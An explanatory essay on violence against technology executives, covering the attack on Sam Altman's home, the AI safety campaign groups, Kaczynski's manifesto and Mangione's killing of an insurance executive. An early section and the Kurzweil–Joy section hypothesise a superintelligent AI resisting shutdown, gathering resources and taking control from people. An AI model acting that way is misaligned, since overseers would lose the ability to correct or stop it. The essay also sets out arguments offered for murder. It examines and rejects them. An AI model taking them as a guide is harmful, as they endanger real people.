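# Violence against technology makers and executives, and how the AI safety movement answers it

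## What do AI safety campaigners want, and what counts as violence?

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama on suspicion of the attack. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had used the public forums of two groups that campaign against advanced AI, and that both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. They still faced questions about what they want and how far they will go to get it.

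The two groups belong to the AI safety movement, which includes researchers, writers and campaign groups working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Its members disagree on policy and have no common leadership. Many of them worry most about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. AI pessimism is the belief that such a disaster is likely on the present course, and critics call people who hold it "doomers".

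### Why some researchers think AI could kill everyone

Campaigners worry most about superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Their argument is roughly as follows. Once an AI system does AI research better than the best human researchers, it can help to design its successor, which can design a better one, and AI could quickly become far more capable than people. Developers train these systems instead of writing their goals line by line, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that a very capable system ends up with goals people would accept, which researchers call the alignment problem. A system far more capable than people that pursued other goals would have reasons to gather resources and to keep anyone from switching it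 off, and people would be badly placed to stop it.

An AI system could endanger people without hating them. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and directs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Holmes in *Das Rennen um Superintelligenz bedroht die Menschheit* that humans usually endanger other species because they want the habitat for something else, not because they want to kill them. The analogy explains how the harm could come about, but it doesn't establish that it will. Evolution shaped humans to compete for resources, and researchers disagree about whether training would give an AI system similar drives.

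Solving alignment might not be enough either. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* points out that people disagree about which values to build in, and that one friendly AI would not necessarily stop an unfriendly one. Stop AI, the more confrontational of the two groups in the news after the Altman attack, goes further. Its written proposal argues that nobody should build a superintelligence because no experiment could ever prove that it will stay safe forever. No experiment could prove that about any technology, so the argument depends on the claim that a mistake with superintelligence, unlike most mistakes, would leave nobody to correct it.

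PauseAI US cites surveys of thousands of AI researchers that put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1 in 6. In September 2026, campaigners gathered outside Downing Street after an Anthropic researcher put the chance above 10% within a decade, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported. These are opinions from people who know the technology, and nobody has a way to measure the probability. But such opinions are no longer confined to outsiders. *Politicians to Humanity* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, and that Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

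People who accept some version of this argument ask for different things. The mildest request is for safety standards that developers of the largest models would have to meet; PauseAI US lobbies for these at state and federal level. A stronger request is for a pause in work on the most advanced systems until developers can show that they are safe. Because a pause in one country would leave companies elsewhere free to carry on, most advocates of a pause also want a treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) outlines a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. Scher models it on arms control agreements and concedes that verifying compliance would be hard.

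Calls to prohibit superintelligence now come from well beyond activist circles. A 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, along with strong public support. Marketing AI Institute lists both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice among the signatories. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute has a stake in that result, though a margin of that size is hard to attribute to wording alone.

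### PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI aims to pause frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) until developers can prove it safe, and to put what follows under democratic control, according to its *About Us* page. Its methods are protests, petitions, public education and lobbying, all within the law. Goldman reports that the Future of Life Institute is its largest funder. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, which appears to reprint a Guardian article, reports that PauseAI had groups in 17 countries by October 2026, and that 681 people volunteered in one week that autumn after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone.

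PauseAI US, which Elmore leads, is a separate organisation that PauseAI records as a California non-profit registered in January 2024. It asks for much the same thing and also obeys the law. It organises demonstrations, lobbies Congress and, according to its *AMA*, runs workshops where members of the public write to their representatives. It does not expect to win its treaty soon, and tells donors that most of its effect will probably come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as reasonable, so that more moderate measures have a better chance. The two organisations have since fallen out over Elmore's public attacks on the character of people who work at AI companies, and PauseAI has formally withdrawn its endorsement.

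Stop AI began as a break with both. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in PauseAI, wanted to break the law in protest; Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out", and in 2024 they launched their own group. It wants governments to ban AGI permanently. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is Stop AI's term for an AI more capable than any one human in every field. Its proposal calls for the destruction of every model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and sets a first limit of 10²⁵ computing operations for training any neural network. It then wants to bring the limit down to 10¹². A modern graphics card gets through that many operations in under a second, so the lower figure would outlaw nearly all machine learning, including the narrow tools the proposal says it would spare. (The authors seem to have confused a total with a speed,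 since they compare their limit to the operations per second of an IBM computer from 2011.)

The group uses sit-ins and blockades, and promises in its proposal that it "will never turn violent". It plans to draw 3.5% of the US population, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest. It takes this threshold from Erica Chenoweth's research on movements that tried to overthrow governments. Colleagues removed both founders from the group in 2025, and its current leaders told reporters after the Altman attack that they remain committed to non-violence.

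All three groups are small compared with the rest of the movement, which mostly does research or policy work. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that campaign groups get very little of the field's money, though Gates founded one and so has an interest in the claim. Money has gone into elections instead. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026, political committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of funds in the US midterms.

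### Other reasons to oppose AI

Many people who dislike AI have thought little about extinction. A march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak and was the largest AI protest Britain had seen. Picture-book illustrators there complained that AI companies had taken their work, and many marchers brought up data centres and their water use. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* divides such movements into a safety camp, which fears a future catastrophe, and an ethics camp, which objects to harm happening now. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new British group with a different starting point. Pull The Plug's *About Us* objects to the damage to industries, communities and the environment, says the group is not against AI, and asks for citizens' assemblies with the power to decide how the country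 uses AI.

The camps overlap more each year. Unions representing teachers and actors signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside Christian organisations, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. Stop AI's proposal combines the camps' demands. It would ban AGI, outlaw AI-generated images and text, stop the use of AI for mass surveillance, and let the members of a profession vote to keep AI out of their jobs.

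An attack on an AI company's staff or buildings doesn't by itself show which fear about AI motivated it. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that protests are often about data centres and unemployment, while the most radical activists focus on extinction. That may be true of the activists, but it is a poor guide to attackers, who can hold any mixture of these views or come to AI from some other cause. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, describes an alleged plot to attack a fight night at the White House with explosive drones. An affidavit links one suspect to a religious anti-government group whose concerns included data centres draining local water.

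### From criticism to attacks on people

Most opposition to AI is speech or close to it, though some has extended to shootings. When the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, the digital rights group Fight for the Future answered with a statement, *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). That statement is criticism, and so is calling an executive reckless or a product deadly. The gathering at Downing Street that month was lawful protest. A hunger strike on a public pavement also appears to be lawful protest, though it puts the protester's life at risk. Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 December 2026.

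Civil disobedience is open, non-violent lawbreaking by people who accept arrest. On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported that the offices were closed that day, a Saturday. A jury later convicted one of the protesters, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespass, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, and the court set her sentencing for 22 June 2026. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* had reported her saying she was ready to serve time. Protesters who accept arrest may still contest their guilt. For an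 earlier trial over its 2024 blockades, Stop AI planned a necessity defence, arguing that breaking the law was justified because OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone.

Property damage goes further than a padlock. Abrams writes that the German group Vulkangruppe sabotaged a Tesla factory out of hostility to Elon Musk, whom it called a "techno-fascist". A threat can disrupt a workplace without damaging anything. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder, had threatened to go to its offices and murder people. He disappeared, and was still missing when Goldman wrote in April 2026.

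The most extreme cases are attacks on people. On 6 April 2026 a man fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson and his son escaped unhurt. Although the bullets hit a building, the shooting seems better classed as an attack on people than as property damage, because anyone who shoots at a family home must expect people to be inside.

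### Where the definitions disagree

Political violence means physically attacking people or property, or threatening to, for a political end. Anti-technology extremism is support for violence or sabotage to stop a technology or the whole industrial system. It does not include nonviolent opposition, however radical the demand. Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on such extremism, made the same distinction when he warned Goldman against grouping people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

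Some activists reject including property in these definitions. The Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental network that set fire to buildings and vehicles in the United States, told its members to avoid hurting anyone, and its spokespeople called the fires non-violent for that reason. The FBI called them terrorism. The activists' distinction has some merit, because property can be replaced, unlike a person. But arson still endangers people, because fires spread and an arsonist can rarely be certain that a building is empty.

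Terrorism is violence by non-state actors meant to advance a political aim by intimidating or coercing people beyond the immediate victims. Laws differ on when property damage counts. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 includes serious property damage meant to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political or ideological cause. The main US federal definition of domestic terrorism requires an act "dangerous to human life", while the regulation that sets out the FBI's duties covers force against "persons or property". If saboteurs wrecked the machinery at an empty data centre to force a change in government policy, a British prosecutor could call it terrorism, but an American prosecutor would first have to show that the act had endangered someone's life.

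Campaigners also disagree about whether harsh words count as violence. When PauseAI broke with PauseAI US, it argued that attacking people's character was inconsistent with its commitment to non-violence. Several commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* thought this absurd, since a movement has to be able to call people untrustworthy. One commenter replied that Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg trial" of all AI company employees, and that this amounted to a call for state violence. Another answered that demanding a criminal trial is the opposite of violence. The second commenter has the stronger argument, as long as the trial is fair and held under existing law. A definition of violence that includes harsh words would put most political argument on the same scale as a firebomb and make it harder to identify the people who are actually dangerous.

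Attacks on executives can be hard to classify as terrorism, because both the British and American definitions require an attempt to influence a government or to frighten the public or some part of it. Someone who attacks one chief executive to scare the others may be attempting neither, and a court would have to decide whether a few dozen company leaders are a "civilian population".

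## What did Ted Kaczynski argue, and why is he still cited?

Ted Kaczynski's attacks are easier to classify, because he named the political cause he was killing for. He was an American mathematician who resigned as an assistant professor at Berkeley in 1969 and later moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs, most of them mailed, killed three people and injured 23. The FBI called him the Unabomber because his early targets were universities and airlines.

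In 1985 Kaczynski killed Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop in Sacramento. In 1994 he killed Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive whom he blamed for repairing Exxon's image after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In April 1995 he killed Gilbert Murray, president of the California Forestry Association, with a parcel bomb addressed to Murray's predecessor. His bombs injured others, including a secretary and a research assistant who had opened other people's post.

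In 1995 Kaczynski sent newspapers a 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and threatened further bombs unless they printed it. The FBI favoured publication, hoping a reader would recognise the author. The Washington Post printed it that September and split the cost with The New York Times. Kaczynski's brother David and David's wife, Linda Patrik, recognised the style, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and received several life sentences. In prison he wrote a second book, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), and he died there in June 2023.

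### The argument for ending industrial society

Kaczynski's argument in the manifesto starts from the claim that people need goals that take effort, and need to reach them reasonably often. He calls this the power process. People in pre-industrial societies went through it by getting food and shelter. Industrial societies have made survival easy for most of their members, who instead pursue what he calls surrogate activities, such as sport, activism, scientific research and making money. He thinks these never fully satisfy anyone, and he blames this for much modern depression and anxiety.

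Kaczynski also argues that industrial life takes away control. A hunter can fight a fierce animal, but someone who lives near a nuclear plant can do very little about an accident there. In his view, large organisations need people to suppress anger and favouritism, and those who absorb these rules most deeply feel powerless, a condition he calls oversocialisation.

He then argues that nobody chose this arrangement. People accept inventions one at a time, and each solves some problem. Cars helped their first buyers, but cities then grew to suit drivers, and many people who would have preferred to walk had to buy cars too. Few people would refuse a genetic treatment for an inherited disease, yet a long series of such treatments would turn human beings into manufactured products. On this view, technology is a single system that grows whether or not anyone wants the result.

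Kaczynski therefore concludes that reform must fail. Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, finds two reasons for this in Kaczynski's 2016 book. The first is that controlling a society's development requires predicting it, which no society can do for long. The second is that a society that restrains itself loses ground to its competitors. For example, a country that gives up fossil fuels leaves more of them for its rivals. If technology continues to develop, Kaczynski expects intelligent machines either to replace humanity or to leave nearly everyone living like well-kept domestic animals.

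Kaczynski argued that a bigger system will do more damage when it breaks down, so "it had best break down sooner rather than later", in a passage that Real Life's *Ted Talks* quotes. He called for a revolution in which a small, committed movement would bring down industrial society everywhere and leave only tools that a village could make for itself, such as water wheels. He accepted that this would cause great suffering and many deaths.

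### Where he got his ideas

Kaczynski took his view of technology mainly from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian who published *The Technological Society* in 1954. Ellul wrote about "technique", his term for every method that people adopt because it is efficient, including management and propaganda as well as machines. He believed that people had lost control of technique and that it was reshaping them to fit its requirements. Kaczynski told a psychiatrist that he was delighted to find an author saying what he already thought.

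Many philosophers object that Ellul treats technology as if it had a will. Doug Hill, who admires Ellul, replies in The Society Pages that technique includes human beings and would collapse without their participation. This answers the objection, but it weakens the case that reform is hopeless, because if the system depends on what people do, they might be able to act differently.

Kaczynski's psychological ideas came from popular science. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) uses journals, drafts and letters now held in two university archives to trace the power process and surrogate activities to the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. He traces oversocialisation, less certainly, to the biologist René Dubos. Kaczynski had been sending bombs for nearly a decade when he first heard of Earth First!, the best-known radical environmental group of the time,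 in about 1987. This undercuts journalists' long-held guess that radical environmentalists inspired the bombings. Kaczynski took his ideal of "wild nature" from an environmental historian, but he valued wild places mostly because people could live there without supervision.

### Does the argument justify the bombs?

A person can accept most of Kaczynski's complaint without approving of violence. Someone who thinks modern work leaves people purposeless could try to change it, or move to the woods, as Kaczynski did. Ellul believed technology was out of control and deliberately offered no remedy. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer whom Hill discusses, agrees with Kaczynski that technology behaves like an autonomous organism, but thinks it makes people freer.

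Kaczynski argues for violence only after ruling out every peaceful remedy, so his case for it depends on his claim that reform is impossible. Moen grants that technological progress is an arms race and that nobody could have predicted the Reformation from the printing press. These points give the claim some support, but they are reasons to think that controlling technology is hard, not impossible. Governments have sometimes managed it. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, for example, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

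Kaczynski could reply that manufacturers just switched to other chemicals and the system kept growing, but that changes what "impossible" means. He conceded in the manifesto that a rational plan might some day solve environmental problems. As Fleming points out, he would still have wanted to destroy the system, because he thought such planning was incompatible with freedom. So his claim is that reform cannot restore the kind of freedom he valued. Even if he is right about that, someone who only wants to prevent a catastrophe has no reason to accept his conclusion that the system must be destroyed.

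Kaczynski's reasons for rejecting reform also count against revolution. If nobody can predict how a society will develop, nobody can predict that a small group will end industry worldwide and that people will then live well in villages. And if societies that limit their technology lose out to those that don't, any country that kept its factories would dominate the ones that had lost theirs. Kaczynski answered that a collapse in the United States would throw the world economy into crisis and give revolutionaries elsewhere their chance, but this is the sort of forecast he said no one could make. He even expected his revolutionaries to use modern technology to win and then give it up.

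Kaczynski's argument that a sooner collapse is better depends on the industrial system being bound to collapse anyway. If it might survive, or shrink gradually, then hastening its end would cause an enormous disaster that might never have happened. Billions of people eat food grown with artificial fertiliser, and Kaczynski wrote that the world's population would "necessarily" fall once industry was gone.

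He could think this harm justified because he barely counted what technology has done for people. Global life expectancy has more than doubled since the late 18th century, and he gives that little weight in either book. He admits that early humans were helpless against disease, but says they could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why people today couldn't be just as stoic about bureaucracy. Kaczynski's answer is that modern problems are imposed on people. Someone may be to blame for those problems, but that doesn't make a child's death from infection any less bad than a boring office job. This seems the most damaging objection to his theory, because if both kinds of suffering are judged by the same standard, people would lose a great deal by giving up industrial society.

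This argument, even if accepted in full, gives no reason to kill the owner of a computer shop. None of the three deaths visibly slowed the development of technology. Kaczynski's public defence was that he had to kill to be heard, but that only explains how to get publicity, and it would serve any cause equally well. In a 1971 journal entry he had given a different motive, "simply personal revenge", and wrote that he did not expect to accomplish anything.

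Prosecutors used that entry to argue that his politics were a pretence, while his own lawyers blamed mental illness. Fleming rejects both accounts. Later in the same entry, Kaczynski wrote that he wanted revenge on the whole scientific establishment for what was happening to freedom, so the revenge was political too. He sought help for depression and anxiety, but there is little evidence that he was psychotic. Fleming argues that Kaczynski's mental state may help explain why he became violent, but only his ideas explain why he chose scientists and executives. That seems right. Kaczynski had decided on revenge 24 years before he published a justification.

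### How Kurzweil and Joy quoted him

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil reproduced a passage of the manifesto about intelligent machines and named its author only on the following page. Kaczynski supposes there that machines come to do everything better than people. People would hand over one decision after another because the machines decided better. Eventually society would be too complicated to run without them, and switching them off would be suicidal. If a small elite kept control of the machines instead, it might kill everyone else or keep them as something like pets.

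The passage shocked Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and became a starting point for his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but admitted seeing "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

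Joy could consistently do both. Kaczynski's account of people handing decisions over to machines describes one way that people could lose control of machines, and a reader can accept it and still want a peaceful remedy. The account doesn't rely on any contempt for modern medicine, on the claim that reform is impossible, or on the power process. Kaczynski does bring in the power process at the end of the passage, where he says that people whom a kindly elite kept in comfort would have to be engineered to stop needing it or to satisfy it with a hobby. Joy and Kurzweil both read the passage and then argued about research policy. Joy wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these developments were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and oversight.

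Newspapers printed Kaczynski's manifesto because he had killed people and threatened to kill more. That doesn't make its arguments weaker, but everyone who discusses it adds a little to the publicity he gained through violence. Moen takes this worry seriously but still thinks discussion is justified, because Kaczynski's ideas are already widely known and it would be worse for them to circulate without careful criticism. This is a good reason to criticise the manifesto but a weaker reason to cite Kaczynski as an authority, since hardly any of his ideas were new. A writer who wants to argue that technology has escaped human control can cite Ellul, who hurt nobody, instead.

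People also cite Kaczynski to discredit causes they oppose. In 1995 the conservative commentator Tony Snow compared the manifesto to a book by Al Gore, then the vice president. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, which disputes mainstream climate science, put Kaczynski's face on billboards in Chicago beside the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?", and soon withdrew them. The comparison was unfair even as a description of how environmentalists behave. A study of 11,562 illegal incidents linked to the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010 found only four fatal attacks, three of them by Kaczynski, who explicitly rejected the environmental movement.

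### Who reads him now

Interest in Kaczynski has grown since about 2010. Gray (2022) describes an online following that calls him "Uncle Ted" and shares memes made from the manifesto's opening line. Much of this is joking or half-joking. Part of the appeal is that the manifesto covers anxiety, environmental damage and artificial intelligence, so many of Kaczynski's concerns "seem prescient in retrospect", as Fleming told The Irish Times (*‘His concerns seem prescient in retrospect’*, 2023). Luigi Mangione, whom police arrested over the killing of an insurance executive in 2024, had given the manifesto four stars out of five in an online review.

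Some readers of Kaczynski's manifesto become followers. Current Affairs' *The Tragedy of the Unabomber* (2023) describes John Jacobi, who came across the manifesto while living on an anarchist commune in North Carolina. He wrote to Kaczynski, hitchhiked to Michigan to read his papers and tracked down other followers around the world.

Far-right attackers have borrowed from him too. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, plagiarised the manifesto, as ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* notes. The man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 copied its criticisms of the left. Kaczynski had spent many paragraphs mocking feminists, socialists and campaigners for racial equality. But he thought nationalism drove technological competition, and he wanted an anti-technology movement to include all races. In 2020 he wrote an essay condemning ecofascists,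 who combine environmentalism with racial nationalism, as an "aberrant branch of leftism". Anarchists fell out with him because he treated racism and sexism as distractions from technology. John Zerzan, a prominent anarchist writer who became a close ally after Kaczynski's arrest, rejected that view and also thought the bombs too likely to hit bystanders.

The closest imitators of his violence are Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS, from its Spanish initials), a Mexican group that began sending bombs to scientists in April 2011. Fleming, quoted in UnHerd, calls ITS the most prominent of the groups Kaczynski inspired and says that it and its offshoots have claimed attacks in Mexico, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece. Those claims aren't proof, and a group that wants to look international has reason to exaggerate.

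Kaczynski's opinion of ITS is harder to establish than his opinion of ecofascists. In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, which appeared five years after the group's first bombs, he called for a disciplined organisation whose only aim was to end the technological system. Scattered attacks on individual scientists don't fit that plan well. But he had carried out scattered attacks himself, and in the same book he held up suicide bombers as examples of commitment.

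### Ending industry or governing one technology

Kaczynski and the AI safety movement share some fears. Moen compares him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about existential risk from AI. Both men worry that competition will push developers to build machines before anyone knows how to handle them, and both think this could cause human extinction. But they disagree about nearly everything that follows from these fears. Bostrom thinks technology could also give people longer and better lives, and he recommends research, stronger institutions and international cooperation.

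Kaczynski differs most clearly from AI safety groups in what would change his mind. If developers could prove that a superintelligence would stay safe and do what people wanted, PauseAI, which asks for a pause until such proof exists, would lose its main objection. Kaczynski would still object, because a machine that met every human need would end the power process, and he regarded comfortable dependence as about as bad as extinction. Fleming observes that no simple change of belief would have made him accept modern technology. Stop AI is harder to distinguish from him, since it wants a permanent ban on AGI and a computing limit that would outlaw most machine learning. Even so, it would leave hospitals, power stations and most of the rest of industrial society alone, and it asks governments to enforce the ban.

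This reliance on governments is another disagreement with Kaczynski. A treaty on AI can only work if states can predict some dangers, agree on limits and catch those who break them, and Kaczynski denied that any society could do this for long. He also thought destruction a better goal than regulation because it is simple to define and can't be undone, whereas a treaty has to hold year after year. Keeping a treaty in force would be difficult, and supporters such as Scher admit that checking compliance would be hard. But destruction would have to be maintained too, because people would remember how to build machines and books would survive. Someone would have to keep suppressing that knowledge, with no state left to do it.

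The two positions are closest in someone who fears extinction from AI and has given up on governments. That person has accepted Kaczynski's claim that reform is impossible, perhaps without reading him. They need not share his hatred of modern life, and may want to stop AI because they value what industrial society has given people. In that case most of his argument is no use to them, because his case for accepting the ruin of industrial society depends on treating those benefits as nearly worthless.

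## Why did Luigi Mangione become a model for attacking executives?

Unlike Kaczynski's followers, who have a long manifesto to read, Luigi Mangione's admirers need to know very little beyond what he did. On 4 December 2024 he shot Brian Thompson, chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, from behind on a Manhattan street. Thompson was 50, a father of two who had trained as an accountant and worked for the parent company for 20 years. Few people outside the industry had heard of him. Police said the words "delay", "deny" and "depose" were on the ammunition, echoing a phrase critics use for how insurers avoid paying claims.

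Police arrested Mangione five days later in Altoona, Pennsylvania. He was 26, came from a wealthy Maryland family and had two degrees in computer science.

### The two criminal cases

Mangione has admitted the killing. On 14 August 2026 he pleaded guilty in federal court to two stalking charges, and prosecutors offered him nothing in return, according to WHYY's *Luigi Mangione pleads guilty to federal stalking charges* (2026). He no longer faced execution because Judge Margaret Garnett had dismissed the federal murder and firearms charges that January. Those charges depended on stalking being a "crime of violence", and she ruled that in law it was not, according to JURIST's *New York judge drops death penalty for Luigi Mangione* (2026). She is due to sentence him on 18 December 2026. Prosecutors want life in prison, while the advisory guidelines suggest roughly 24 to 30 years, according to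 Miller's *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* (2026).

New York State is prosecuting him separately for second-degree murder and on weapons and forgery charges. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers want Judge Gregory Carro to dismiss the case, because New York protects defendants more than the US Constitution does from a second prosecution for the same act. In a filing quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York prosecutors seek to sustain their case against Luigi Mangione*, state prosecutors answer that the two cases concern "different harms, different evils". Carro set a hearing for 10 December. Robert Mintz, a former federal prosecutor, told Miller that Carro might drop some of the lesser charges but would probably keep the murder charge.

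Carro had already dismissed the terrorism-related charges, including one of first-degree murder, in September 2025. He accepted that Mangione was hostile to the insurance industry, but did not find adequate evidence that Mangione had meant to intimidate the public or change government policy. Other courts could decide differently on other evidence.

### What his writings show about motive

Police found Mangione carrying a three-page handwritten note addressed "To the Feds". In it, he wrote that he had worked alone and apologised for the distress he had caused, but said "it had to be done". He called insurers parasites and complained that Americans pay more for health care than anyone else but don't live longer. He wrote that he did not claim to be the most qualified person to make the full argument.

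In court he gave a more personal reason, saying he had spent years in severe pain from a broken back while "navigating the obstacles of the health insurance system". But UnitedHealthcare had never insured him. CNA's *Luigi Mangione admits killing insurance CEO, pleads guilty in federal case* reports that he chose the company's investor conference after observing that executives and investors would attend it, "not doctors, nurses and patients". Mangione seems to have killed Thompson for representing the industry, not for anything Thompson had done to him. His courtroom statement warrants some caution because he was awaiting sentence and had reason to stress his own suffering.

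In January 2024, Mangione posted an ambivalent review of Kaczynski's manifesto on Goodreads. He wrote that Kaczynski was "rightfully imprisoned" for maiming innocent people, but that it was more accurate to see him as an "extreme political revolutionary" than as a crazy Luddite. He then quoted a stranger's comment that violence becomes necessary when all other communication fails. The review alone explains little, because it doesn't mention health insurance and many people have praised the manifesto without hurting anyone.

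In a 2025 court filing, Manhattan prosecutors quoted a notebook passage in which Mangione wrote that Kaczynski had made some good points but had bombed innocent people, which turned him into a monster and let the public dismiss his ideas. Mangione expected people to judge the killing of one insurance executive differently. He apparently agreed with Kaczynski that violence could get an argument heard, but thought Kaczynski had picked the wrong victims. His plan assumed that Thompson was not innocent, which Mangione's defenders would have to show.

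### How many people sympathise with him

Most Americans who had an opinion of Mangione disliked him from the start. Miami Herald's *How do Americans feel about Luigi Mangione* reported that in the first poll after the killing, 61% viewed him negatively and 18% positively. The Economist/YouGov (2024) surveyed 1,553 adults in mid-December and found that 20% viewed him favourably, 43% viewed him unfavourably and 37% didn't know. (The favourable figure often appears as 21%, the sum of two rounded numbers, and YouGov's *Presidential pardons, billionaires, and Luigi Mangione* (2024) gives it as 23%.) More adults under 30 viewed him favourably (39%) than unfavourably (30%).

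Emerson College Polling asked voters that same month whether the killer's actions were acceptable, and asked again in August 2026. Its *23% of Voters Consider Themselves Supporters of the Democratic Socialists of America* (2026) reports that 17% called them acceptable both times, while the share calling them unacceptable rose from 68% to 72%. Among voters under 30, acceptance went from 41% to 39%, too small a change to be meaningful in a group that size. In the later poll, acceptance fell with age, to 6% among people 70 and over, according to The College Fix's *Nearly half of young adults call Luigi Mangione's actions acceptable*. Party mattered less than age, with 22% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans calling the killing acceptable in 2024, according to Washington Examiner's *Plurality of young voters believe UnitedHealthcare CEO killing was justified*.

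The highest figures come from college students. Generation Lab, a polling firm, surveyed 1,026 of them in December 2024, and 48% called the killing totally or somewhat justified. The New York Sun's *Nearly Half of College Students Believe Suspected CEO Killer Luigi Mangione Was* attributed this view to nearly half of "young Americans", but the firm had surveyed only college students. Asked to choose a side, 45% of the students picked Mangione, 17% picked Thompson and 37% picked neither, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Nearly Half of College Students Sympathize More With Accused Murderer Luigi Mangione*.

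Someone might have a favourable opinion of Mangione because they pity a man in pain, or because they hate insurers, and still think he should go to prison. Emerson's question is better because it is about the killing itself, but people can call one past killing acceptable without wanting another, let alone being willing to commit one. A survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, suggests that much of the sympathy is anger at insurers. ABC News' *Most Americans blame insurance profits and denials alongside the killer* reports that about 8 in 10 adults said the killer bore a great deal or a moderate amount of responsibility for Thompson's death. Most also put some of the blame on insurers' profits and refusals to pay, though less than on the killer.

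Committed supporters are a much smaller group. By August 2026 they had given more than $1.5 million to his legal defence, according to a volunteers' website cited in WNYC's *Mangione pleads guilty in federal court, leaving fate of state trial uncertain* (2026). Donating to his defence isn't an endorsement of murder, but a few admirers have gone further. Associated Press' *New York man pleads guilty to cyberstalking in threats to relative* (2026) describes a man who celebrated the killing and harassed a member of Thompson's family. Dodge Landesman, a YouTuber who came to court on the day of the guilty plea to see whether support was waning, thought the crowds outside had shrunk.

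### Is denying care a form of killing?

Landesman told The Spectator Australia that it is never right to take a father from his children. He also said that Thompson was responsible for at least hundreds of thousands of deaths and that Mangione "was avenging lives and trying to save them".

Defenders who make this argument often call what insurers do "social murder". Friedrich Engels used the term in 1845 for the early deaths of English factory workers. He argued that a society commits murder when it knowingly keeps people in conditions that will kill them. These defenders argue, roughly, that an insurer helps to cause a patient's death when it takes the patient's money for years in return for a promise to cover treatment, then refuses to pay for care the patient needs to survive. In their view, executives know that some refusals will end in death, and their companies profit from those refusals.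 They conclude that because the law doesn't treat such deaths as killings, only force will stop or punish the executives.

Some of this is right. Refusing necessary care can kill people, and UnitedHealthcare was refusing more of it. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that in 2022 the company's private plans for older Americans refused 22.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay, up from 10.9% in 2020. Thompson took over in the middle of that period. But a refusal rate doesn't show how many patients died or how many of them treatment would have saved, so it can't support a number like Landesman's.

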